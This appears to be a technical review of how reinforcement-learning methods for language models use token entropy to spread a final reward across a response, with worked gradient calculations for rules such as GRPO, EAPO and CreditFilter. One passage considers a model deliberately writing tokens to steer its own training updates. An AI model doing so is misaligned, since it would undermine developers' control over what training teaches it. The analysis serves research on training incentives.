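# Using a language model's own uncertainty to assign credit in training

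## How a reward is spread over a response, and where the model's uncertainty comes in

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of the many choices behind an outcome deserve the reward or blame for it. The problem is acute for large language models because developers often score only the end of a long text. For example, the model writes out its reasoning on a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and the training procedure receives a single number, usually 1 or 0. That number doesn't identify the line where the reasoning succeeded or went wrong. A growing family of methods assigns credit using the model's own uncertainty about what to write next, which the model produces anyway. These methods use that uncertainty to guide training, which in turn changes it.

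### From one score to an update

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes in the prefix (the prompt and all the tokens so far) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until the response ends. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of the next token a given the prefix s.

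Training aims to raise the expected reward. The answer checker is an ordinary program with no gradient to follow, but the policy has one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the gradient of the expected reward works out as the average, over sampled responses, of

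R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

This is the policy gradient. Each term ∇ log π is the direction to move the network's parameters to make the sampled token more likely given its prefix, and the reward R sets how far to move. In practice, trainers first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt, from R. The difference estimates the advantage, or how much better the outcome was than expected. The update makes the sampled tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

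*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives a short proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The next-token probabilities after a prefix always sum to 1, so equal pushes on every possible token, weighted by each token's probability, cancel out. The proof requires the baseline to depend only on the prefix, not on which token was drawn, and this requirement becomes important once the formula includes uncertainty.

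Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The procedure samples a group of responses, scores each one, and computes for response i

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a problem 8 times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. A correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation; the sample version gives +1.62 and −0.54.) GRPO then gives every token in a response that response's advantage.

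The two positive and six negative advantages in the example sum to zero. If all eight answers had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing. DAPO, a common variant, keeps the group advantage but, in the form *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes, uses only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Both methods also clip the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which limits how far they push that probability on one batch of responses.

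### Uniform credit and the price of anything finer

Uniform credit gives every token in a response the same advantage. A correct response may contain a false start that the model later abandoned, and in the example that false start also receives +1.73. A wrong response may contain forty lines of sound algebra and one mistake, and all of it receives −0.58. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for easy word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, so a single advantage can apply to tens of thousands of token choices.

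Mishra and colleagues call this a credit assignment failure. That is fair for a single response and too strong for the average over many. The final reward is an unbiased, if very noisy, sample of how good any given token was, so over enough responses the pushes on a token that made no difference cancel out, while those on a decisive token accumulate. Using the group's own mean as the baseline only shrinks the expected update by a constant, 7/8 for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation, with right-or-wrong rewards, changes how heavily each prompt counts. What uniform credit costs, then, is mostly samples. (Clipping, and GRPO's averaging over response length, add distortions of their own.)

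Mishra and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses. The responses' gradients spanned only about two independent directions at every group size, which they link to uniform credit. But the experiment varied only the group size and did not test token-level credit, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Credit can be assigned more finely, but this takes more computation. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method on which GRPO is based, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict at every token the reward still to come. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at each token when only the last token receives a score. VinePPO instead estimates the expected reward at a prefix by having the model finish the response many times from there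 and counting the correct endings. Sampling eight continuations from every prefix of a 10,000-token response would mean generating 80,000 continuations, each on average half as long as the original response.

A third option is to score the reasoning step by step with a process reward model. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this, giving each token the sum of the normalised scores of the current step and all later ones. Such a model learns from judgements of individual steps, which someone has to produce. Zhang also cautions that critics and process reward models remain proxies until researchers calibrate them against real continuations or interventions. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO and its relatives have largely replaced all these approaches in practice.

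### Token entropy, and three things it is not

The next-token probabilities cost nothing extra, since the model has to compute them in order to write at all. Their spread is the usual measure of uncertainty. Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the policy's distribution at a prefix,

H = −Σ p log p

summed over the vocabulary and, with natural logarithms, expressed in nats. Take a prefix at which three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their contributions are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so H is about 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 the entropy is about 0.15. An even choice among 2.8 tokens would have the entropy of the first distribution; for the second the equivalent is 1.17 tokens, hardly a choice.

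Surprisal is minus the log probability of the sampled token. In the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the possible surprisals are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61, and their probability-weighted average is the entropy. In the distribution (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the most likely token has a surprisal of 0.03 and the least likely has 4.61, so a very surprising token can occur even where entropy is low. The proof about baselines relies on the fact that the prefix determines entropy before a token is sampled, whereas surprisal depends on which token is sampled.

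Entropy is also different from the confidence that a model states when asked how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer letters, using four models and two multiple-choice benchmarks. The computed confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 62 to 80% of the time. For confidence stated in words, the range was 53 to 65%, and these ratings predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option exam, and found that stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence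 in the token probabilities.

The ranking of the two signals is less settled than these results suggest. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons with opposite results, and shows that the better signal can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. The ranking hardly matters for credit assignment. It is more important that evidence about one signal does not carry over to the other, and that entropy in the middle of a derivation also differs from the probability of a final answer letter.

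Low entropy also doesn't indicate correctness. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) took wrong responses from two base models, went back to stretches where the policy had been confident, and sampled 64 continuations from each. Only 7% of the smaller model's continuations and 3% of the larger model's reached the right answer. High entropy doesn't always mark an important decision, either. If the three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are "so", "thus" and "hence", the entropy is 1.03 nats, the same as if they led to three different solution methods.

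### Four places where uncertainty can enter

The most direct way to use the model's uncertainty is to multiply the shared advantage at each token by a weight computed from the policy's distribution at that position. The best-known example is a mask that, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, keeps the 20% of tokens in a batch with the highest entropy and drops the rest. Other rules use a smooth curve instead of a cutoff, or add a term to the advantage instead of multiplying it. In most of these rules, the answer check still decides the sign of the advantage, so uncertainty affects only how strongly training raises the probability of each token in a correct response or lowers it in a wrong one. Uncertainty can also be used to weight whole responses. *SCARL* (2026) redistributes reinforcement among the responses in a group according to the model's confidence in each.

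Uncertainty can instead determine where to divide a response into segments, which are runs of consecutive tokens that share one advantage. High-entropy positions are natural candidates for the boundaries. The value of each segment has to come from another source, such as new continuations that start at the boundary.

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to divide up, because the model learns to imitate a supplied text, but it still assigns credit implicitly. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised and reinforcement methods in one form, in which each token's ∇ log π is multiplied by a coefficient. For supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token. Some newer losses replace the 1 with a function of the probability that the model currently gives the target token. This coefficient is normally positive, so training makes every target token more likely, but at different rates.

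Finally, uncertainty can be the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses training that rewards the model for producing responses with concentrated probabilities, without checking its answers. Its derivations show that one step of optimisation, with a penalty for moving away from the old policy, makes already confident responses even more likely. Uncertainty therefore determines both the sign and the size of the update, and an incorrect response gets the same reward as a correct one if the model is equally confident in both.

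### Stop-gradient

A weight computed from the policy depends on the policy's parameters, so the software that calculates gradients will differentiate through the weight unless the code applies a stop-gradient. With a stop-gradient, the program still uses the weight's value but treats it as a constant when it takes the derivative. Practitioners call such a weight detached.

Consider a token with weight w and advantage A, and let the training objective contain w × A × log π. The full derivative has two parts:

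w × A × ∇ log π + A × log π × ∇w

The first part of the gradient is the weighted policy gradient the designer intended. The second part, A × log π × ∇w, changes the weight itself, and stop-gradient removes it. Removing it makes sense because this part depends largely on how the objective is written. Many programs write the same objective with the ratio of new to old probability in place of log π. At the start of an update the ratio is 1, so the second part becomes A × ∇w. Since log π is negative, the two versions have opposite signs. With entropy as the weight and a correct response, the log π version would push entropy down and the ratio version would push it up.

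Yeo and colleagues detach their entropy weights, so that no gradient flows through them. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) do the same with an entropy term that they add to the advantage. They contrast this term with the older entropy bonus, which puts entropy into the objective and deliberately leaves it differentiable, so that every update includes an explicit push towards a more uncertain policy. They write that their term preserves the original optimisation dynamics, but this is true only in the narrow sense that no gradient flows through the entropy. The term still affects how training proceeds, because they also say that high entropy at a token in a correct response leads to a larger update, which sharpens the distribution, and the lower entropy then shrinks the next update.

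Detaching the uncertainty changes even less when the uncertainty is the reward, because the policy gradient never differentiates the reward. It makes highly rewarded responses more common, so if confident responses receive high rewards, the policy becomes more confident whether or not the code detaches the uncertainty.

### An incentive, or only a loop

Entropy falls both in Cheng and colleagues' account and under the confidence reward, but for different reasons, and the central question about all these methods is which reason applies. A self-referential incentive is a term in the expected update that favours higher or lower uncertainty because the policy's uncertainty determines its own credit or reward. A feedback loop requires only that uncertainty affects the updates and the updates change uncertainty, whether or not any term favours the change. For example, weighting uncertain tokens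 heavily may well make them certain sooner, simply because the policy learns fastest there which continuation works.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike made a similar distinction for recommendation systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). A recommender can improve its click predictions by predicting better, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. In their terms, an incentive for the second behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve measured performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. Even without an incentive, the behaviour may still occur incidentally. In small test environments, learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not pursue such incentives, but they often did once the researchers added an outer loop that replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best. By the same reasoning,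 an update rule without a self-referential term does not fully guarantee that training won't favour shifts in uncertainty, if developers then choose among training runs by a score that such shifts can raise.

The theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they later meet, expresses this distinction as a formula. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits a new model's error into its error on current data plus the change in error caused by the model's effect on the data. The paper calls reducing the first term "learning" and exploiting the second "steering". Ordinary retraining involves only learning, because it treats the data as fixed in every round even though the data shift between rounds.

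Detached token weights have the same structure, with the weights in place of the data. Each update treats the weights as fixed, and the next recomputes them from the changed policy. The closest match is a variant in the founding paper, *Performative Prediction* (2020), that takes one gradient step per round. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also present a theorem that retraining settles at a stable point, but it requires a strongly convex loss. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, so the theorem does not guarantee that entropy will settle at any particular level.

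Neither an incentive in this sense nor a feedback loop involves intent. A model that deliberately wrote certain tokens to control later updates would be a separate phenomenon. It would need some knowledge of the training rule and of its own place in it, whereas an incentive term can change the entropy of a policy that has no such knowledge. Deliberate steering could also occur under uniform credit, where the formula doesn't use uncertainty. A derivation can therefore show whether an update contains a self-referential term, and a record of entropy can show that uncertainty changed, but evidence of intent would have to come from experiments that vary what the model knows about its training.

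## Rules that turn uncertainty into token credit

Published rules for weighting tokens all start from the policy's next-token probabilities, but they differ in which tokens they favour. Some favour uncertain tokens whether or not the answer was right, and others favour confident steps. In a third group, which tokens are favoured depends on the outcome. The method names are ambiguous, because EAPO, HAPO, SAPO and GTPO each stand for more than one method. For example, the HAPO in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) rescales entropy to between −1 and 1 and uses it to adjust several training settings, while the HAPO in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) concentrates updates on uncertain stretches of text.

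### Uncertain tokens, whatever the outcome

The simplest rule is the 80/20 mask, which Wang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025). It multiplies the shared advantage by

w = 1 if H ≥ τ, and w = 0 otherwise

where τ is the entropy that only the top 20% of tokens in the training batch reach. A correct response then raises the probability of its uncertain tokens alone, and a wrong response lowers the probability of its uncertain tokens alone.

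The rationale comes from more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The least uncertain tokens were mostly word endings, bits of code and parts of formulas. The most uncertain included "however", "suppose", "since" and "thus". Wang, Yu and colleagues call these forking tokens because they think these tokens determine the direction of the reasoning. The vocabulary alone can't establish that, since the model can also be uncertain about mere wording. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the next-token distribution. Raising it only for tokens above 0.672 nats gave better accuracy than raising it only for those below, and lowering it for tokens above that threshold hurt accuracy more than lowering it for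 those below. The model evidently benefits from variety at uncertain positions, but this doesn't show that those positions deserve all the credit.

Cheng and colleagues keep every token and add a bonus to its advantage:

new advantage = A + min(αH, |A|/2)

with α = 0.4 when they train with GRPO. The cap prevents the bonus from changing the sign of the advantage. With the earlier example's advantage of +1.73 for a correct response, the bonus stops growing at about 2.2 nats. With −0.58 for a wrong one, it stops at about 0.72.

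They chose entropy because, in the responses they examined, it was higher not only at connecting words but also in sentences where the model checked its own work and in kinds of reasoning it rarely produced before training. They decided against directly rewarding reasoning-like words because an earlier method of that type had taught a model to repeat the words without reasoning. The bonus is positive whether the response is correct or wrong, so it increases the reward for an uncertain token in a correct response by up to half and reduces the penalty for one in a wrong response by up to half. The 80/20 mask, by contrast, puts the whole penalty on uncertain tokens.

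In their CreditFilter method, Zhao and colleagues measure a token's worth by the forking value of its prefix, which is the variance, over the policy's choices of next token, of the probability of ending with a correct answer. They prove that the expected forking values along a response add up to V(1 − V), where V is the policy's chance of solving the prompt. For a prompt the policy solves a quarter of the time, the total is 0.1875. They then look for the non-negative weight w that brings w × A closest, in mean square, to the change in success probability caused by the sampled token. Under an assumption about entropy ranks, the best weight is proportional to the forking value, apart from a factor that depends on how likely success already was.

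Measuring a forking value takes many continuations, so Zhao and colleagues split it into two factors. The fork probability,

C = 1 − Σp²

is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. It costs nothing to compute: it is 0.62 for the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.06 for (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). The other factor, the fork consequence, is half the mean squared difference in success probability when the draws do differ. CreditFilter treats this factor as roughly constant, and its weight follows the fork probability alone:

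w = max(2^(−q/λ), ε)

Here q is the token's entropy rank within its own response, from near 0 for the most uncertain token to 1 for the least. The width λ is 0.10 for correct responses and 0.14 for wrong ones. These values approximate how quickly the fork probability falls with rank in the untrained model. In a correct response, the weight halves with every tenth of the ranking until it reaches the floor ε = 0.1, about a third of the way down. Wrong responses have no floor, and their least uncertain tokens receive a weight below 0.01. The floor raises the average weight in correct responses to about 0.2, nearly the same as in wrong responses.

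CreditFilter adds two safeguards to the formula. It multiplies the credit for a correct response by one minus the share of correct responses in its group, so easy prompts count for less. It also gradually returns to uniform credit as the average entropy of the batch rises from 1.5 to 3.0 nats, because Zhao and colleagues suspect that many uncertain tokens at that level are just choices between interchangeable wordings.

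An example in their appendix shows the main weakness. Suppose a response consists of two coin flips and is correct exactly when the second comes up heads. Both positions have the same entropy and a fork probability of 0.5, but the first has a forking value of 0 and the second has 0.25. No weight that uses only the next-token probabilities can distinguish them. Resampling could show how often real text resembles this example.

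### Confident steps, whatever the outcome

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, started from the size of the gradient and arrived at the opposite preference. Their method, Entropy-Modulated Policy Gradients (EMPG), trains agents that alternate between reasoning and actions such as a web search. Its central result concerns the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. If the policy samples token k, the derivative of log pₖ with respect to that token's own logit is 1 − pₖ, and with respect to any other logit it is −pᵢ. Squaring these and adding them up gives 1 − 2pₖ + Σp². Averaging over the tokens that the policy might sample then gives

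expected squared gradient size = 1 − Σp²

This equals 1 − exp(−H₂), where H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a variant of Shannon entropy that gives more weight to likely tokens. The same advantage therefore changes the logits much more at an uncertain position than at a confident one. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that this reinforces confident correct steps too little and produces large, noisy updates at uncertain steps.

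The expression 1 − Σp² is also CreditFilter's fork probability. Zhao and colleagues take a high value as a sign that the choice may matter and raise the weight, while EMPG treats the same value as a distortion and lowers the weight. The algebra can't settle which is right, because it gives the size of an update, not its usefulness. The complaint that confident steps get small updates is stronger for errors than for correct steps. A token with a probability of 0.97 can't become much more likely, but when the policy chose such a token in a failed attempt, the small downward push makes the policy slow to unlearn it.

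EMPG works on whole steps, where a step is one round of reasoning plus an action. It averages the token entropies in each step and rescales the averages so that the most confident step in the batch has h = 0 and the least confident has h = 1. The advantage of step t becomes

A × exp(−hₜ) / (batch mean of exp(−h)) + ζ × exp(−hₜ₊₁)

and EMPG then subtracts the batch average from the result. The first term gives the most confident step e times (about 2.7 times) the weight of the least confident. It offsets the gradient effect only roughly, because it uses Shannon entropy averaged over a step instead of the Rényi entropy at each token.

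The second term is a bonus for reaching a point where the policy is confident about its next step, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Wang, Liu and colleagues call it future clarity and set ζ to 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the task. At 0.05, the bonus varies only between 0.018 and 0.05, which is small compared with an advantage of +1.73. But unlike a token weight, it rewards the policy's own confidence, and their appendix derives it as a reward.

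The average gradient size conceals large differences between tokens at one position. With the probabilities (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the squared gradient is about 0.001 if the policy samples the first token and 1.92 if it samples the last. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, point out that this puts two recommendations in conflict. One is to train on high-entropy positions, and the other is to stop low-probability tokens from dominating the updates, although tokens sampled at uncertain positions tend to have low probabilities. Their filter compares the sampled token's surprisal with the entropy of its position:

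relative surprisal index = 1 − surprisal / H

The index averages zero over the policy's possible choices. Training keeps a token only if its index lies between a negative lower limit and a smaller positive upper limit. For the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three tokens score 0.33, −0.17 and −0.56. For (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the most likely token scores 0.80 and the least likely about −29, so suitable limits would exclude both. Because the index uses surprisal, two possible tokens after the same prefix can receive different weights.

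### Letting the outcome decide

Yeo and colleagues object to rules that treat credit and blame alike. In a failed response, the 80/20 mask concentrates the penalty on positions where the policy still had alternatives, some of which might have rescued the attempt. The bonus of Cheng and colleagues relieves those positions but adds no correction for confident errors. Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization, the EAPO of Yeo and colleagues, reverses the preference with the sign of the advantage. It rescales entropy to a value h that is 0 at or below the batch's 10th percentile and 1 at or above its 90th, and sets

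w = 4^h / (response mean of 4^h) when A > 0

w = 4^(−h) / (response mean of 4^(−h)) when A < 0

The weights in each response average 1, and no token receives more than four times the weight of another.

The rationale is "surprising success, repeated failure". A success that included an uncertain choice is less likely to happen again on its own, so it needs more reinforcement. A failure that included a confident stretch will probably recur, as the low recovery rates in the paper's resampling test suggest, so it needs more correction. The paper also derives the formula as the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards placing credit on the favoured tokens and penalises departures from uniform credit. This derivation explains the formula's exponential shape, but the preference for uncertain successes and confident failures is an assumption.

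Xie, You and colleagues (2026) reached the same asymmetry in *ACPO* from a different observation. They paired a correct and a wrong response to the same AIME problem, marked the first substantive error in the wrong one, and compared the entropies around it. The two responses had similar entropy before the error, and afterwards the wrong one became more uncertain. High entropy in a failed response may therefore be a symptom of an earlier mistake. This supports sparing the uncertain tokens that follow an error, but it is weaker support for penalizing the confident ones, because the similar entropies before the error mean that unusual confidence didn't mark the mistake either.

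ACPO, or Asymmetric Credit Policy Optimization, replaces entropy with δ, which is one minus the probability of the most likely token. Xie and colleagues argue that entropy depends too much on how the remaining probability spreads over a large vocabulary. For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.7, δ is always 0.3, but the entropy is 0.61 nats when one other token has the remaining 0.3 and 1.99 nats when 100 tokens share it equally.

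When the sampled token is not the most likely one, ACPO multiplies a positive advantage by 3δ and any other advantage by 3(1 − δ), with δ detached. When it is the most likely one, as it was about 84% of the time in ACPO's training, the multipliers are 2 + δ and 1 − δ, and δ stays differentiable. The gradient through δ makes the update depend more strongly on δ than the multiplier 2 + δ alone would. Making the top token more likely lowers δ, so when the advantage is positive, this gradient opposes the ordinary update, and the 2 compensates. At the start of an update, the two gradients combine to a factor of 3δ. For a negative advantage they combine to about 3(1 − δ), so all four cases end up on the same scale. The constants suit the objective that ACPO extends, Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (one of the methods called SAPO), which replaces clipping with a smooth curve.

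An earlier rule with the same preference is the GTPO that Tan, Wang and colleagues proposed in *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025). (Simoni, Fontana and Rossolini have a different GTPO.) It changes the reward itself, by comparing a token with the tokens at the same position in other responses to the prompt:

correct: α₁ + α₂ × n × H / (sum of H over the n correct responses)

wrong: −α₁ − α₂ × m × (1/H) / (sum of 1/H over the m wrong responses)

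The counts n and m include only responses long enough to reach that position. Suppose two correct responses have entropies of 1.2 and 0.4 at some position, and α₁ and α₂ are both 0.5. Their tokens receive 1.25 and 0.75, which add up to 2, the same total as before. If both responses are wrong, the rewards are −0.75 and −1.25, and the confident token takes the larger penalty. (One caption in the paper describes the opposite treatment of failures, but the formula and the main text agree with each other.)

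Because this rule divides by entropy, and half of all tokens have almost none, it is sensitive to tiny differences in entropy. If a token at 0.001 nats and one at 0.1 nats share the extra penalty, the first receives 99% of it, although both are nearly certain. Tan and colleagues add a small constant to the fractions for numerical stability, and its size therefore matters a good deal. They also convert the rewards into advantages by subtracting a mean, separately for successes and failures. If the mean for successes covers only the tokens of correct responses, every token with a below-average reward gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely even though the answer was right. Their definition also assigns zeros to the tokens of wrong responses, and including these would lower the mean, so fewer tokens in correct responses would get negative advantages.

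### One response under four rules

The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies the shared advantage in a response of five tokens, with entropies of 0.05, 0.10, 1.20, 0.02 and 0.60, treated as the whole batch. The advantage is +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one, and these values matter only for the capped bonus of Cheng and colleagues. EAPO is the version of Yeo and colleagues. EMPG would normally average the five tokens into one step with an entropy of 0.39, but the table treats each token as a step and omits the future-clarity bonus.

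| Rule | Answer | Token 1 (0.05) | Token 2 (0.10) | Token 3 (1.20) | Token 4 (0.02) | Token 5 (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 mask | either | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped bonus | correct | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Capped bonus | wrong | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| EMPG scaling | either | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.47 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| EAPO | correct | 0.54 | 0.58 | 2.11 | 0.53 | 1.23 |
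| EAPO | wrong | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.60 |

For a correct answer, token 3 receives the most credit under every rule except EMPG. For a wrong answer, the mask puts all the blame on token 3, while the other three rules give token 3 the least blame and token 4 the most. EMPG and EAPO assign credit differently for correct answers but almost identically for wrong ones.

These factors multiply the advantage, but the size of the update also depends on the gradient. Zhao and colleagues prove that 1 − Σp² never exceeds the entropy in nats, so the typical (root-mean-square) gradient on the logits at token 4 is at most √0.02, or 0.14. If the entropy at token 3 comes from four options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, the typical gradient there is 0.81. EAPO's weights for a wrong answer change these figures to at most 0.20 for token 4 and about 0.28 for token 3. The uncertain token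 still gets the larger downward push, but the difference is far smaller than under uniform credit.

### Ranking within a response or across a batch

Whether a token counts as uncertain depends on which tokens it is compared with. The 80/20 mask uses one threshold for the whole batch. Suppose the batch also contains a second five-token response, with entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.30. The top 20% of the ten tokens are the two with entropies of 1.20 and 0.60, both from the first response. If the first response was wrong and the second right, the update consists entirely of penalties, and the correct response contributes nothing to it. Ranking tokens within each response would keep one from each, with entropies of 1.20 and 0.30.

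Zhao and colleagues argue for ranking tokens within each response in CreditFilter because, under a batch threshold, long, uncertain, wrong responses keep most of their tokens, while short, confident, correct ones can lose all of theirs. Ranking within the response gives every response of a given length the same average weight before the safeguards apply. Replacing entropy with any measure that rises and falls with it also leaves the order unchanged. In their training runs, the 80/20 rule scored higher when it cut tokens within each response than when it cut them across the batch.

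Their theory supports ranking tokens within each response less than it may seem to. The total V(1 − V) is an average over all the responses to a prompt, and they note that it doesn't determine the total for any single response. A response with no real decision in it still has a most uncertain token, and ranking within the response gives that token full weight even if its uncertainty is only 0.05 nats. A token's rank also depends on tokens that the policy hasn't written yet, so its weight is no longer a function of the prefix alone, and their derivation therefore needs an extra assumption about ranks.

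Yeo and colleagues mix the two comparisons. They use percentiles of the whole batch to decide what counts as uncertain, then divide by the mean within the response, so no response gains or loses credit overall. EMPG takes both its scale and its mean from the batch, so responses that are confident throughout receive more total weight, which is the reverse of what the mask does. Its scale runs from the lowest to the highest entropy in the batch, so one extreme step can compress the others into a narrow range. The capped bonus makes no comparison and uses entropy in nats.

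*ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2027) standardises each token's entropy against all the tokens that the policy wrote for the same prompt, then passes the result through an S-shaped curve to get a gate between 0.01 and 1. The gate scales a separate correction to the advantage, based on how far the policy's probability for the sampled token has moved from that of a frozen reference model. Comparing tokens within one prompt prevents hard problems from crowding out easy ones, although credit can still move between responses to the same problem.

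Tan and colleagues' GTPO narrows the comparison further, to tokens at the same position in each response. But the 200th token may fall in the set-up of one solution and in the last line of another. For their correction term, Yu and colleagues instead group tokens by their position as a fraction of the response's length. They acknowledge that tokens grouped this way may still come from different stages of the reasoning.

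## What the gradient equations say about incentives to shift uncertainty

A single update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the policy sampled, so an incentive can only show up in the average update over all the continuations the policy could have sampled from a prefix. For each rule, the question is whether that average includes an incentive for the policy to change its own uncertainty, or whether uncertainty only scales terms that would be there anyway.

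The calculations below assume no clipping and fresh samples, meaning responses drawn from the same policy that the update changes. They also treat the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's rewards as known constants. This last assumption is mild because Zhao and colleagues prove that with GRPO's finite groups of independent responses, the average advantage of a response is still proportional to its own reward minus the prompt's pass rate. Derivations not attributed to a named paper are original to this section.

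### Credit that depends only on the prefix and the outcome

Let Q(a) be the probability of a correct final answer if the policy picks token a at some prefix, and let V be the average of Q over the policy's choices there. Suppose a rule gives the token credit c₊ if the answer turns out right and c₋ if it turns out wrong, and suppose both numbers are detached and depend only on the prefix. The average update at that prefix is

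Σ π(a) × [Q(a) c₊ + (1 − Q(a)) c₋] × ∇log π(a)

Because π∇log π equals ∇π, this splits into two sums:

(c₊ − c₋) × Σ Q(a) ∇π(a) + c₋ × Σ ∇π(a)

As in the baseline argument, the second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The first sum is the direction that raises the chance of success from this prefix, and uniform credit produces the same sum. Uncertainty affects the update only through the credit gap, c₊ − c₋, which sets how fast the policy learns from this prefix.

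The update changes the logit of token a by the gap times π(a) × (Q(a) − V). Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the others 20%. Then V is 0.40, and a gap of 1 changes the logits by +0.10, −0.06 and −0.04, which lowers the entropy. If the third token has the 60% success rate instead, V is 0.28, the logits change by −0.040, −0.024 and +0.064, and the entropy rises. If all three tokens are equally likely to lead to a correct answer, the logits don't change. Doubling the gap doubles each change but keeps its sign, so whether entropy rises or falls depends on which token is more likely to lead to a correct answer.

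An earlier token also gets no credit for leading to a prefix with a large weight, since each token's credit contains only its own weight. The policy therefore can't collect more credit by steering towards uncertain text. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe the scaling part of EMPG in similar terms, as an adaptive learning rate that depends on the state. (Their actual weights average entropy over a step and rescale it across the batch, so they don't fully meet the condition.)

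The formula also covers rules that treat successes and failures differently, with a surprising result. At a pass rate of 1/4, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Without its division by the response mean, the EAPO of Yeo and colleagues would give a credit gap of

1.73 × 4^h + 0.58 × 4^(−h)

where h is the rescaled entropy. The gap runs from 2.31 at the most confident prefixes to 7.07 at the most uncertain. At a pass rate of 3/4 the two advantages trade places, and the gap starts at 2.31, dips to 2.00 and ends at 2.74. On average, then, reinforcing uncertain successes and punishing confident failures does not produce two separate effects. The two preferences add up to one learning speed per prefix, and on easy prompts they largely offset each other.

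The formula agrees with a published result for a special case. CreditFilter multiplies the credit for correct responses by one minus the pass rate p. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with uniform token weights, this doesn't change the direction of the average update but multiplies its size by p + (1 − p)², which is between 3/4 and 1. Substituting their damped advantages into the credit gap gives the same factor.

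Yeo and colleagues' theoretical argument for sparing uncertain tokens concerns individual updates. They prove that penalising one sampled token shifts probability towards alternatives that were already likely, and that a stronger penalty increases this shift. For example, if the policy samples the 0.2 token from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the update penalises it with strength 1, the first token's share of the probability held by the other two tokens rises from 62.5% to about 67%. With interchangeable tokens and small steps, these shifts cancel when averaged over the tokens the policy might have sampled, so the theorem describes a side effect of noisy updates rather than a steady pull towards certainty.

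### What a change of speed can still do

A weight that only changes learning speed can still affect where training ends. If the weight falls towards zero as the policy becomes confident at a prefix, the policy almost stops learning there, so a confidently wrong choice may still be there at the end of training, even though no term rewards the confidence. The weight also changes how fast the policy learns at some prefixes relative to others. Zhao and colleagues prove that Adam, the usual optimiser, makes the same update if every gradient throughout training is multiplied by one constant, provided that gradient clipping is inactive and a small stabilising constant is negligible. A mask with an average weight of 0.2 therefore doesn't slow training fivefold, but it does change which prefixes influence the updates most.

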